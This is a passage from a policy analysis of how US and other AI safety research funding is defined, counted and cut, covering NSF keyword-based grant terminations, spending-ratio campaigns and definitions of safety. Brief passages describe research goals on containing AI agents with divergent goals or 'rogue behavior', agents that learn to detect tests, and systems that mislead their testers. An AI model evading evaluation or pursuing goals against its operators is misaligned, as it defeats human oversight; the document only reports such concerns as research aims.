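The control research nevertheless addresses the main concerns of people who fear losing control of AI. In its guide for applicants, DARPA asks for methods to contain agents whose learned goals differ from what their operators want, including automated scientists that exhibit "rogue behavior". It also wants models that recognise when a task is beyond their abilities and stop to ask a person for help, and tests that remain informative when an agent has learned to detect them. One failure it describes is a system learning a skill in training and then applying it to the wrong goal in a new situation. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme sought to prevent much the same failure in 2023, when officials still called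 such work safety.

A narrow count based on the content of research should therefore include most of the control and interpretability work. One of the original interpretability challenges, on evaluating AI systems for scientific discovery, is partly about making those systems more useful to scientists. The robustness research is more mixed, because stopping an attacker from taking over a frontier model belongs in the count but protecting a small image-recognition system on a drone probably doesn't.

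The strongest reason to leave AI Forge out is that DARPA wants it to produce AI that the armed forces can rely on. DARPA also expects the research to speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies. Making AI agents easier to control also makes them easier to use in war. But most of AI Forge qualifies under the test that auditors applied to nanotechnology, because its researchers would mainly be studying the risks of the technology itself.

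People outside government recognised AI Forge as safety research. A copy of the call to universities, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, appeared on LessWrong, a forum that many frontier-risk researchers read. In *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, Griffin (2026) called the programme a government channel for the kind of safety research that foundations and AI companies had previously funded. Griffin was writing for a company that sells grant-application software, so he had an interest in making the opportunity sound important.

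Universities were interested too. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first request for information. Later in 2026 the organisers added a fourth heading, "AI Assurance", and a challenge on controlling AI systems that do research on their own, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*.

It is also unclear how much money to count, because DARPA and NSF have not published a total budget. Griffin expects each project to receive about $750,000 to $3 million and last up to a year, and guesses that between 20 and 60 projects might run at once. On those assumptions the programme would cost $15 million to $180 million a year, a range too wide to be much use. In August 2026 GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. Anyone counting money already paid for research would probably have found none at that point,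 and anyone counting announced funding would have had no official figure to use.

### Whether money followed the new name

Published figures put CAISI's budget at no more than $10 million in 2024 and at $15 million later. If the Center for AI Policy and the Institute for Progress were measuring the same thing, the budget grew by at least half. But the earlier figure is an announced maximum and the later one is an operating budget, so they suggest an increase without establishing one. Neither is a congressional appropriation for fiscal year 2025, 2026 or 2027, and without those appropriations it is unclear from these figures whether any increase came before or after the name change.

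Even a real increase could have several explanations, since Lutnick gave CAISI more to do, including assessing foreign models, and frontier AI became much more capable in the meantime. The $15 million is less than a fifth of what the Institute for Progress says CAISI needs. Dropping the word "safety" may have helped the institute survive under an administration that distrusted the term, but it had not brought in as much money as the institute's supporters wanted.

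The clearest losers were people working on fairness and synthetic content, who lost their place in the consortium's agreement. This case is weaker evidence than Britain's that a narrow definition pushes people out, because the hostility came before the narrower definition. Republicans had attacked Biden's AI policy as left-wing before they took office, and officials deleted "AI fairness" three months before they gave CAISI its narrower list of risks.

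## Keyword screening of US research grants after January 2025

NIST deleted "AI fairness" from an agreement that had never offered its members grants. NSF officials went further in 2025 by searching the agency's grants for disfavoured words and cancelling many of the projects they found. They took the words from a report that Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee had published in October 2024, a month before Donald Trump was elected president.

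### The Senate committee's list

Staff working for Senator Ted Cruz of Texas wanted to measure how much NSF had spent on projects promoting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or what they called "neo-Marxist perspectives". According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the staff downloaded descriptions of 32,198 grants that NSF had awarded between 20 January 2021 and 4 April 2024. They identified the most common words and phrases, picked the ones they associated with DEI, and added others from two published DEI glossaries. The list had 699 entries under five headings: status, social justice, gender, race and environmental justice.

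A computer program tagged each description with the listed terms it contained, and the staff then removed grants in stages.

| Stage | Grants left | Share of all grants |
|---|---|---|
| All NSF grants in the period | 32,198 | 100% |
| At least one listed term | 29,099 | 90% |
| More than one listed term | 25,981 | 81% |
| Passed a spreadsheet formula that checked context | 12,295 | 38% |
| Still had more than one listed term | 6,580 | 20% |
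| Left after removing words with other scientific meanings | 3,514 | 11% |
| Left after staff read 1,461 grants individually | 3,483 | 11% |

The formula matched words only when they were used together, so it would match the phrase "cultural bias" but not a description with "cultural" in one sentence and "bias" in another.

The final 3,483 grants were worth more than $2.05 billion. Because nine in ten NSF grants contained at least one listed term, this total depended mostly on the later filters. The staff did not publish the formula or say which words they had treated as ambiguous. They read fewer than half of the final grants individually, though the ones they read accounted for 62% of the money.

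The list includes "biased", "discrimination" and "equity", all of which researchers on algorithmic fairness use. It does not include "fairness", "misinformation", "trustworthy", "privacy" or "safety". Some of the listed words also have technical meanings in AI. A model "discriminates" between cats and dogs when it tells them apart, and engineers use "barrier functions" to show that a robot will stay within safe limits.

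The staff tried to remove grants that used "barrier" in a scientific sense, but they missed some. *Defending Hidden Figures*, a report by House Science Committee Democrats, gives examples of materials science grants that were still in the final database, along with a study of female leopard seals.

### Whether the grants had become political

The committee argued that the Biden administration had imposed a political programme on science. A White House task force had told agencies to build DEI into "all aspects of science planning, execution, and communication". By the committee's count, 0.29% of grants starting in 2021 centred on DEI, compared with 27% of new grants in 2024. The staff said this work crowded out research on the physical world and damaged public trust in scientists. Their examples included a $5 million award for an AI education project aimed at "gendered racial equity". The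 project seems to have been about who learns to build AI, so even a broad count of AI safety spending probably wouldn't include it.

The committee's figure for 2021 looks too low. The Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001* reports that DeepAudit, a nonprofit that uses AI to analyse research, found that NSF had awarded $3.4 billion that year to grants containing at least one of seven DEI terms. That is more than the committee found for a period of over three years. The committee's stricter rule would explain a lower total, but not why it found almost no such grants in 2021. The spending database might have held less text about the earlier grants, which would exaggerate the rise.

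Critics replied that scientists had used this language because the law encouraged it. Congress requires NSF to weigh every proposal's "broader impacts", and one of the seven goals it lists is to expand the participation of women and under-represented groups in science. Applicants may choose another goal, but many chose that one. The Democratic staff argued that most of the grants were listed because of such passages. For instance, engineers studying how fluid moves in the brain during a concussion had mentioned outreach to "underrepresented minorities".

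Sometimes the keywords described the science itself. Darby Saxbe, a neuroendocrinologist who studies how men's brains change when they become fathers, told NPR that her proposal contained "diverse" and "underrepresented" because she wanted to avoid studying only affluent white men living near a university. She said this made for better research.

NSF gave applicants a reason to write about diversity whether or not it mattered to their research. This supports the complaint that government policy was shaping proposals, but it also makes such wording poor evidence of what a project was for. To show that DEI projects had displaced better science, the committee would have needed reviewers' scores or the proposals that NSF rejected.

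The Democratic staff also overstated one of their criticisms. They estimated that more than 70 of the listed grants were mistakes even by the committee's standards, because the committee had rejected 31 (2%) of the grants it read. But the committee had already removed those 31, and the same error rate among the 2,053 grants it did not read would give about 44 mistakes.

### From a listed word to a terminated grant

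Trump ordered agencies to end "equity-related" grants soon after he took office in January 2025. NSF cut off researchers' access to their grant money from 28 January to 3 February and began a review. House Science Committee Democrats reported that NSF's leaders told staff to check about 10,000 grants that contained listed words. Staff either cleared each grant or put it aside for closer examination. NPR's sources said the first search had picked out about 20% of grants, which would mean NSF searched roughly 50,000.

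On 11 February Cruz published the committee's database and asked for "significant scrutiny" of the grants in it. NSF said at the time that it could not stop payments on active grants solely because they might conflict with Trump's orders.

Grant terminations began to appear in public records in April 2025. Tarar, Zhou and Elzamzami (2025) examined 1,986 of them in a student project, *An Analysis of Funding Patterns, Directorates, and Geographic Distribution*, using data from Grant Witness, a nonprofit tracker. More than 1,400 dated from May. The tracker only started collecting data in April, so it may have missed earlier cases.

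#### The agencies' account in court

Researchers at the University of California filed the lawsuit Thakur v. Trump in June 2025. The government told the court that agencies had decided on each grant individually. Judge Rita Lin was unconvinced. She noted in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that the termination letters gave no reasons specific to the cancelled grants. She ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore the funding while the case continued.

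In July 2026 the agencies gave a different account in statements of fact, which they signed to avoid discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. NSF and four other agencies admitted choosing grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration", according to Chambers' *UC researcher plaintiffs file for class certification and summary judgment*. The researchers' lawyers then asked for a ruling without a trial (Farella Braun + Martel, *Notice of Motion and Combined Motion for Summary Judgment and Class Certification*, 2026).

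Higher Ed Dive reported that NSF told the court it had taken its keywords from the Senate report, and that it mentioned further terms about misinformation but did not list them. Staff ran the words through an internal search tool and selected grants by "general criteria" instead of assessing each one. They notified researchers by form letter and did not consider what each researcher would lose. NSF gave the court a list of the University of California grants it had terminated this way, but did not say which words had led to each termination.

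NSF also said that it had not given the money to other projects, so at the University of California, at least, the money taken from these grants did not pay for new research on frontier risk.

The Justice Department argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not apply to grants awarded by competition (Law360, *DOJ Seeks To Beat UC Researchers' Challenge Of Grant Axings*). Funding agencies have to favour some subjects over others, but the researchers' lawyers objected that the agencies had picked viewpoints to suppress and then searched existing grants for them (CalMatters, *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions*).

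In May 2026 an appeals court upheld part of Lin's order and reversed part of it. On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, which left in place a ruling that the cuts probably violated the First Amendment, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). That ruling is preliminary, and Lin had scheduled a hearing for 20 October on the researchers' request for a final one.

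Whether researchers got their grants back depended partly on which court heard the case. In September 2025 another judge allowed the administration to make cuts worth more than $1 billion (The Guardian, *Judge allows Trump to cut more than 1bn*, 2025). By then NSF had terminated nearly 2,000 grants and reinstated 420.

### How far the wording has changed

The strongest evidence that people have reworded grants comes from health research. For a study in *The BMJ*, researchers searched the abstracts of 17,701 grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for words that news reports had identified as politically sensitive. These words became 25% less frequent between January 2024 and June 2025, according to the BMJ Group.

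The steepest fall, from 11.11 to 5.42 per 1,000 words, came between October and November 2024, before Trump took office. Some people may have changed their wording as soon as he won the election. But researchers usually write abstracts months before an award, so part of the fall may have come from a different mix of grants in November.

Comparing individual grants avoids that problem. The researchers compared the 2024 and 2025 abstracts of 1,967 grants and found that diversity-related words disappeared at ten times the rate of other words. Many of these were continuing grants, so the projects had probably changed little. But the study could not establish why the words disappeared or whether the research had changed too.

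DeepAudit found an even larger fall at NSF. The share of grants containing DEI terms dropped from 34% in 2022 to 9% in 2025, and the money awarded to such grants fell from $3.4 billion in 2021 to $400 million in 2025. The Washington Free Beacon presented this as a success for Trump, but Leif Rasmussen, DeepAudit's director of technology, said applicants might be doing the same research and describing it differently. He planned to follow individual scientists to find out.

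The number of NSF grants mentioning "climate change" fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, while mentions of "extreme weather" rose, according to Government Executive's *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals*. Trent Ford, the Illinois state climatologist, applied to NSF in late 2024 to study how climate conditions could affect farming in the Midwest. His team promised in the proposal to talk to a diverse group of farmers. NSF liked the proposal but asked the team to remove that line and confirm that it would talk to "all American farmers". The team did so, and NSF approved the grant in April 2025.

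Keyword screening continued in 2026, when NIH staff had to certify that grant documents did not contain terms identified by a text analysis tool, though nobody had given them the list, according to Government Executive's *'Highly problematic for a thousand reasons'*. A programme director said a phrase such as "diverse perspectives" would need a written justification or a synonym, such as "various perspectives".

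### What is known about AI grants

Neither the BMJ study nor DeepAudit's analysis is about AI, and neither counts the grants on algorithmic fairness, misinformation or trustworthy AI that the government terminated or that researchers reworded.

The House Science Committee Democrats found that grants worth $217 million on the Senate committee's list mentioned "artificial intelligence". The largest grant on the list was $29 million for a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The centre's director said he didn't know why the committee had included it, "because we're an AI resource for the nation". This evidence is indirect, because a grant can mention AI without studying it and NSF would not necessarily terminate a grant on the list.

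In the directorate that funds most of NSF's AI research, Tarar and colleagues classified 56.7% of terminated grants as focused on DEI, compared with 68.3% for NSF as a whole. They classified grants by keyword, so these figures reflect wording more than purpose. The other 43.3% of the directorate's terminated grants may include research on misinformation, which NSF searched for separately, and grants that officials stopped because of where the researchers worked. In the summer of 2025, NSF suspended grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, over accusations about antisemitism and transgender athletes, so an AI researcher there could have lost funding without using any listed word.

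It is unclear which grants from NSF's fairness programme with Amazon survived, or whether NSF still invites proposals on responsible technology. At least one large project, the Maryland institute for trustworthy AI, survived and was still giving out small grants in August 2026.

### How relabelling can look like a cut

Suppose a research agency funds ten AI projects in 2024, at $1 million each. Four test whether software makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others, and their abstracts use the word "fairness". The other six test how software performs in unfamiliar conditions, and their abstracts use "reliability".

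In the first case, three of the fairness teams relabel their work in 2025. They replace "fairness across racial groups" with "reliability for all users", but run the same tests on the same data. In the second, the agency cancels three fairness projects and funds three new reliability projects. In the third, it cancels the three fairness projects and funds nothing in their place. The table shows what a keyword search would find in each case.

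| Invented scenario | Grants found under "fairness" | Grants found under "reliability" | Projects testing for unequal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2025, three teams relabel their work | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 2025, agency replaces three projects | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2025, agency cancels three projects | 1 | 6 | 1 |

A keyword search shows fairness grants falling by 75% and reliability grants rising by 50% whether fairness projects are relabelled or replaced. But relabelling leaves all the fairness research in place, while replacement ends most of it. Someone who used "reliability" as a rough guide to frontier-risk research would report $3 million of growth in both cases, even if none of the projects involved frontier AI.

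If the agency funds nothing new, the combined total falls from ten grants to seven, so the loss is at least visible. This is the closest of the three cases to what happened at the University of California, because NSF said it did not reallocate the money, although some researchers elsewhere were relabelling their work at the same time.

An analyst might not be able to tell from the abstracts whether a team relabelled its project or replaced it, because the relabelled versions no longer mention racial groups. The analyst would have to follow each team and read its full proposal or published results.

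### Spending figures that cross 2025

Tracking fairness spending by keyword will probably exaggerate any real fall after 2024, because NSF applicants who previously had reasons to mention diversity and bias, even when these were a small part of their work, then had reasons to omit the words even when the work continued. In March 2025, NSF told applicants not to avoid particular words as a way of complying with Trump's orders, but its request to Ford's team shows why they might do so anyway.

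Adding synonyms such as "reliability" to the search would pick up relabelled fairness projects, but also many projects that had always used those words. The change in wording also has no clear starting date, because NIH abstracts had begun to change before Trump took office. From late 2026, the government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" will disrupt the first step of the search too.

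The effect on a safety total depends on how researchers relabel their work. If they call fairness research "reliability" or "robustness", a broad count stays the same because it includes all three. But the robustness figure, the closest thing to a narrow count in the Federation of American Scientists' study of NSF, would rise. Relabelling fairness research worth 2% of AI funding as robustness would raise the robustness share from 6% to 8% without any new robustness research. If researchers remove every reference to preventing harm, the broad count falls.

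Terminations also change the figures for earlier years. Suppose NSF awarded $1 million in 2023 and cancelled the grant in 2025 with $400,000 unspent. A series based on announcements would still show $1 million for 2023, while one based on payments would show $600,000 spread over several years. If a court then restored the grant, the payments would resume.

The safest approach is to end the old keyword series in 2024 and start a new one in 2025. Analysts could then classify a sample of grants from both periods by hand, using proposals and results, to estimate how much of the gap between the two series reflects a real change in the research funded. They should list terminated and reinstated grants separately.

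### Whether broad labels exposed technical safety work

One argument for a narrow definition is that grouping technical safety research with fairness exposed it to cuts aimed at DEI. There is some evidence that a grant's wording could put technical AI research at risk. The Senate committee's list included a grant on neural networks that are "strongly biased towards" recognising textures instead of shapes, a technical weakness of the kind that robustness researchers study. The phrase "biased towards" apparently put the grant on the list.

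The UCLA and Illinois project in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme may have run a similar risk. NSF had said the project would help prevent bias and discrimination, and "discrimination" is on the Senate list. If the word also appeared in the grant's official description, a broad account of the project's benefits would have made the grant easier to find by keyword search. But one listed word was not enough for the Senate committee, and there is no evidence that NSF terminated the project for its wording.

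Officials seem to have cut at least one project outside AI because of its label. A scientist at the Department of Agriculture told Grist that the administration had eliminated a project on growing plants without soil because it was marked as climate research. The scientist said the project had little to do with the climate and was labeled that way only to please the Biden administration. This is the closest parallel to the claim about AI safety, but it rests on one anonymous account from another agency.

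The list itself counts against the claim, because the committee did not include "trustworthy", "responsible" or "fairness". Calling a project trustworthy AI would not by itself have brought it up in the search. The official label may even have helped protect fairness researchers, because it let them describe their work without words such as "discrimination" or "equity". The broader-impacts rule, which applied to every NSF applicant, probably created more risk. A researcher working only on the control of frontier AI could have promised to recruit students from under-represented groups, just as the concussion researchers promised outreach.

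Testing the claim would require comparing technical safety grants that mentioned fairness with similar grants that did not. If NSF terminated a larger share of the first group, after allowing for outreach promises and where the researchers worked, the broader description probably did some harm. NSF could make that comparison much easier by publishing the words its search tool found in each terminated grant.

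## Spending ratios in the campaign for frontier-risk funding

Campaigners for frontier-risk research often cite the ratio of a large sum, such as the defence budget or what companies spend on building AI, to a small figure for safety spending. Defining safety spending narrowly raises this ratio, but the choice of the large sum often affects it more.

### Under $0.1 billion for safety, $800 billion for defence

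The "Statement on AI Inconsistency" is a draft open letter for experts to sign, which its writer posted on an online forum. In the version published as *A better statement on AI risk*, the writer argues that superintelligent AI threatens the United States as much as all military threats combined, and asks why the country then spends $800 billion a year on its military but less than $0.1 billion on AI alignment and safety.

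The defence figure rounds the $820 billion military budget for 2024, which covers far more than research. The writer inferred the safety figure from the US AI Safety Institute's $10 million budget and an estimate that worldwide spending on AI safety was $0.1–0.2 billion, rather than adding up American grants. The comparison is meant to be between sums of public money, but the writer does not say how much of the worldwide estimate came from governments.

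A broad count would probably contradict the $0.1 billion figure. Estimates from the Federation of American Scientists suggest that NSF alone may have spent $80–120 million a year on research mainly about trustworthy AI. But defence spending is so much larger that the choice between a broad and a narrow count makes little difference to the message. Adding $120 million from NSF to the institute's $10 million would still leave defence with about 6,000 times as much. If the entire $2.8 billion federal request for AI research in 2026 counted as safety, the ratio would be about 280 to one.

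The writer used a ratio for a political reason. Governments could accept the earlier "Statement on AI Risk", which ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, then fund a small institute and feel they had done enough. A demand tied to the military budget would be harder to satisfy with a token sum.

*If you spend 8000 times less on AI alignment*, a revised letter, equates the military risk to a powerful country with, at most, an 8% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. Dividing 8% by the spending ratio of 8,000 gives 0.001%, the AI risk that would justify the current budget. Anyone who believes the risk is that low must also be nearly certain that the experts will never persuade them otherwise, because even a 0.05% chance of coming to accept a 2% risk would account for the full 0.001%. For comparison, the letter cites median estimates of 2.1% from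 superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, and 5–12% from AI experts.

Commenters objected to inferring how much to spend from the size of the risk. One replied that a reader could reject the argument just by believing that military spending is 8,000 times more helpful to their goals, and added that military spending also rewards constituents. Another said the letter lacked the concrete plans that "translate into a budget". The writer answered that uncertainty about what works should reduce spending, but not by a factor of thousands. A 50% chance that extra money helps halves its expected benefit compared with certainty.

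The letter's argument is a good answer to anyone who says nothing can be done. But it assumes that when money helps, it reduces AI risk about as efficiently as military spending reduces military risk. The letter states this assumption in a footnote and offers little evidence for it.

The proposal had little backing. The writer admitted having no connections, resources or experience, and did not expect replies from the two campaign groups they had emailed. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, another copy of the revised version, lists one signatory, Knight Lee.

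### Ratios built on company spending

Other campaigners compare safety spending with spending by the AI industry. Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of a podcast interview with the technology critic Tristan Harris, attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell the claim that 2,000 times as much money goes to making AI more powerful as to making it safer. The summary does not give the two sums, so readers cannot tell whether either includes public money.

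A chart on *Faster Than Oversight*, Globaia's website about AI's dangers, puts AI spending at 200 to 1,200 dollars for every dollar of safety spending. The ratio depends on whether all capital spending by big technology companies counts as AI spending, and whether the companies' own safety teams count as safety spending. The chart's listed sources include philanthropic funders and company filings, but no government budget.

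The notes accompanying the revised Inconsistency letter also contain a ratio of this kind. The figures are $200–600 billion for capabilities and $0.1–0.2 billion for alignment, a ratio of between 1,000 and 6,000 to one.

These ratios are a poor measure of what a government is doing, because most capabilities spending is private. Suppose the world spends $0.2 billion on safety and $200 billion on capabilities, a ratio of 1,000 to one. If a government adds $100 million for safety, the ratio falls to 667 to one. If companies then increase total capabilities spending to $300 billion, the ratio returns to 1,000 to one, even though the government has done what campaigners asked.

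There is still a case for comparing public spending on AI safety with what companies spend on AI development. The companies' systems create the risk, so the amount of research needed may grow with their spending. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, calls for faster investment in research to keep pace with commercially driven growth in AI's capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists adds that companies may have too little incentive to do much of the research on trustworthy AI, which gives public funders a reason to pay for it. Both arguments support spending more, but neither shows that public spending should be a fixed fraction of what companies spend.

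### The call for one-third

On 24 October 2023, about a week before the Bletchley Park summit, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) released the first version of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which proposed a spending target that a funder could apply to its own budget. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that they wanted companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on making AI systems safe and ensuring that people use them ethically.

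The version published in *Science* in May 2024 keeps the fraction and applies it to "major tech companies and public funders". The money is meant for "addressing the above R&D challenges and ensuring AI safety and ethical use". Those challenges include overseeing systems that can mislead their testers, understanding how models work, evaluating dangerous capabilities, and developing methods to "mitigate biases" and tools to defend against influence operations, biological risks and cyber-attacks that use AI.

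The paper's title refers to extreme risks, but its spending target is broad. NSF's fairness programme would count towards it, and so might much of the biological and cyber defence in Britain's 2026 security package. Campaigners who cite the target as a call to spend one-third of AI research money on frontier risk are asking for more than the paper proposes.

Some retellings changed the target. In the press release on Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, the target is at least one-third of "their budgets" for "assessing and mitigating risks". This version omits "ethical use" and the restriction to AI research budgets. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, November 2026), an economics paper, keeps the original wording on both points.

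The paper also describes one-third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". This description is loose, because if the other two-thirds all went to capabilities, safety would get half as much. It fits better if a large part of the budget goes to something else, such as applying existing AI in other sciences. Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one, according to The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*.

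#### How far NSF was from the target

One-third of NSF's nearly $800 million a year for AI research is about $267 million. The table compares this amount with the Federation of American Scientists' estimates. The dollar amounts are illustrative, except those in the first row.

| What counts as current spending | Share of AI funding | Dollars a year | Target as a multiple of current spending | Progress towards the target |
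|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated programmes | 2.5% | $20 million | 13.3 | 8% |
| Grants mainly about robustness and safety | 6% | $48 million | 5.6 | 18% |
| Grants mainly about trustworthy AI, low estimate | 10% | $80 million | 3.3 | 30% |
| Grants mainly about trustworthy AI, high estimate | 15% | $120 million | 2.2 | 45% |
| Grants with at least a partial focus on trustworthy AI | 18% | $144 million | 1.9 | 54% |

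Using the same study, budget and target, a campaigner could cite the first row to say that NSF spends almost nothing, while an official could cite the fourth to say that the agency is nearly halfway to the target.

The original wording partly supports the official. Bengio and colleagues ask funders to allocate money to particular problems, and ordinary grants can do that as well as specially named programmes can, so 2.5% is too low. However, the federation's total includes privacy research, which is not among the challenges Bengio and colleagues list. Without it, robustness, interpretability and fairness come to about 10%. NSF was therefore probably closer to a third of the way to the target than halfway from 2018 to 2022, the years the federation studied.

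The target looks much further away if the whole third has to go to frontier risk. Even if all the robustness and safety research counted toward it, NSF would have needed to spend more than five times as much on that research.

A funder that adopted the broad target could also meet part of it by relabelling existing research. Going from 15% to one-third would take about $147 million a year of additional trustworthy AI research, or the same amount of relabelled research. The target comes with no stated method for checking whether the research is new.

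### How the Emerging Technology Observatory counts safety papers

To support their claim that safety is neglected, Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about it. One of their two sources is the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research. ETO counts papers, so its share does not directly measure spending.

ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are intended to do, with minimal harmful side effects, in real-world conditions. The definition covers robustness, explainability, alignment with human intentions, unwanted bias, and monitoring and control. It excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, as well as the use of AI against problems that exist independently of it, such as crime or network intrusions. GAO's auditors made a similar distinction in nanotechnology.

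To apply the definition at scale, ETO's analysts first labeled a set of articles by hand. Its staff then wrote simple rules, mostly keyword-based, to guess whether a paper was about safety, and kept those that were right about at least 74% of the papers they flagged. They used these rules to label a larger set, trained a classifier on the results, and ran it on every English-language AI article in their database.

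ETO defined AI safety broadly because researchers have not agreed on a definition and it wanted to include most of the term's plausible meanings. It warns readers mainly concerned about longer-term risks that its numbers may cover a different body of research from the one they have in mind.

ETO's first analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of AI research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* presented the 2% as a sign that safety was getting more talk than research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, but the share was still about 2% because the rest of AI research had grown too.

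ETO's newer data suggest a share closer to 3%. ETO's *AI safety* dashboard for 2019 to 2024 lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21% of the safety total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine as roughly 10% of English-language AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety's share would then be about 2.8%. This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded, and ETO had also improved its database, so the apparent rise since the 2% estimate may not be real.

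The 2% figure therefore suggests that AI safety research is neglected even when safety is defined broadly. The broad definition makes the figure harder to dismiss, because an official cannot object that it leaves out fairness or explainability. But a campaigner who quotes it as the share of research on frontier risk overstates the size of that field.

A narrower definition does not always produce a smaller share. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. It limited its safety category to frontier AI and misalignment, and put fairness in one separate category and reliability and explainability in another. Even so, 4.2% of the papers qualified as safety research. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only two of the conferences.

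The narrower count most likely found a higher share because it looked only at leading conferences, whereas ETO's total includes a vast number of papers applying AI to subjects such as medicine. A campaigner who wants a small percentage can get one by measuring safety as a share of a broader field, without narrowing the definition of safety.

### What a small total can leave out

Critics say narrow counts miss useful technical work. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of research into which features of a CV lead an algorithm to rank it highly. The research is about hiring, but its method might help researchers understand other models. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference study, 955 were about interpretability or adversarial robustness. Excluding them would cut the safety share from 4.2% to 2.5%.

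A defender of narrow counts can reply that a larger total hides gaps. The same 2,328 papers included only nine on AI control and three on biological risk. A funder could therefore support a lot of interpretability research and almost nothing on containing a system that resists its operators. These counts understate the work under way because the study excludes workshop papers, preprints and reports, where much safety research appears.

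A second reply is that some of the work counted in a broad total would happen without public money. Bengio and colleagues write that some aspects of robustness improve as models get larger, while others do not improve or even get worse. Companies have commercial reasons to pay for larger models, so public money may add more where size does not help. That supports counting only some robustness research, which takes more work than including or excluding the whole topic.

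Small totals may also reflect missing data. SCSP (2024), an American technology policy group, found no standardised, timely and accurate reporting of federal spending on AI research, and spending was hardest to determine for individual programmes. CSET's *Spurring Science*, a study of US research grants, called for more work on which AI topics the grants support. Without such data, a campaigner who finds only $10 million may have counted only the spending labelled "safety".

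This objection is strong against the Inconsistency statement's figure of $0.1 billion, which is based on one institute and a worldwide estimate. It is much weaker against the claim that the United States spends far more on defence than on AI safety, because the missing grants cannot exceed the federal AI research budget by much. Agencies can count the missing grants more easily than campaigners can, because they have the full proposals.

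### Whether ratios have moved budgets

The clearest evidence that spending ratios influenced funding would be a legislator or minister citing one when increasing a budget, or an agency setting a minimum share for safety. The best-documented increases appear to have had other causes.

NSF announced its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, eight months before Bengio and colleagues published their target. The programme followed "a year of negotiation", according to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*. When NSF announced the first awards, its director said the agency considered safety "paramount" to the responsible growth of AI. But those awards, spread over several years, equalled about 1.4% of one year's AI funding.

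British ministers did not cite a ratio when they justified AISI's 2026 increase. Spending on nanotechnology safety rose after Maynard called for 10% of research money to go to it, but companies also wanted the research. A ratio could still have influenced officials in private, or helped campaigners get a meeting.

Companies can commit a share of their resources to safety more easily than governments can, because they control their own computing power. As Gan recounts, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. A participant in the discussion under *Why does the US spend less than $0.1 billion/year on AI alignment/safety?* wrote that the team responsible kept complaining that it did not get what it had been promised. This account is second-hand, but it illustrates why a promised share needs an outside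 check.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed minimum shares of computing power for safety research that outsiders could inspect. Gan points out that cloud providers can already see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but telling safety research from capability research is harder. An inspector enforcing a minimum share would therefore have to decide what counts as safety research, just as someone counting grants does, and a company's permission to keep building its models would depend on the answer.

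## Whether a broad definition unites present-harm and frontier-risk advocates

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety as all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, a definition they call the Safety Conception. Its main rival, the Catastrophic Conception, limits the field wholly or mainly to large-scale harms from future systems. They hope that dropping this limit would bring researchers who study bias and researchers who study loss of control into one discipline.

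### The case for one field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's technical argument is that most safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and that the same methods often serve both present-harm and frontier-risk advocates. Language models write both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because they learned from text containing both. Under the Catastrophic Conception, a team testing today's models has to argue that its results will carry over to more advanced systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that this requirement favours people who already worry about catastrophe, because two teams could run the same experiment and only one would think to describe it in the required terms.

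Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that a funder who ranks every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent should do better than one who rules out some topics in advance. They therefore want funders to accept proposals that don't mention catastrophic risk, and politicians to hear from both groups. They also want AI companies to stop running separate ethics and safety teams.

They anticipate the worry that research on catastrophic risk would lose out. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it deserved to. But they also suspect that it doesn't deserve to, which is unlikely to reassure people campaigning for frontier-risk funding.

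The Safety Conception also leaves out some research that present-harm advocates care about, such as work on who may legitimately hold power over AI, or on justice for people AI has already harmed. A project that helps rejected loan applicants challenge an algorithm's decision might not qualify if it does nothing to prevent future harm.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that linking safety to human extinction puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and leads people who doubt the extinction scenarios to resist safety measures. They write that a wider framing would bring in more people, which could lead to more funding. Kasirzadeh has also argued that institutions that deal with present harms build the capacity to deal with later ones.

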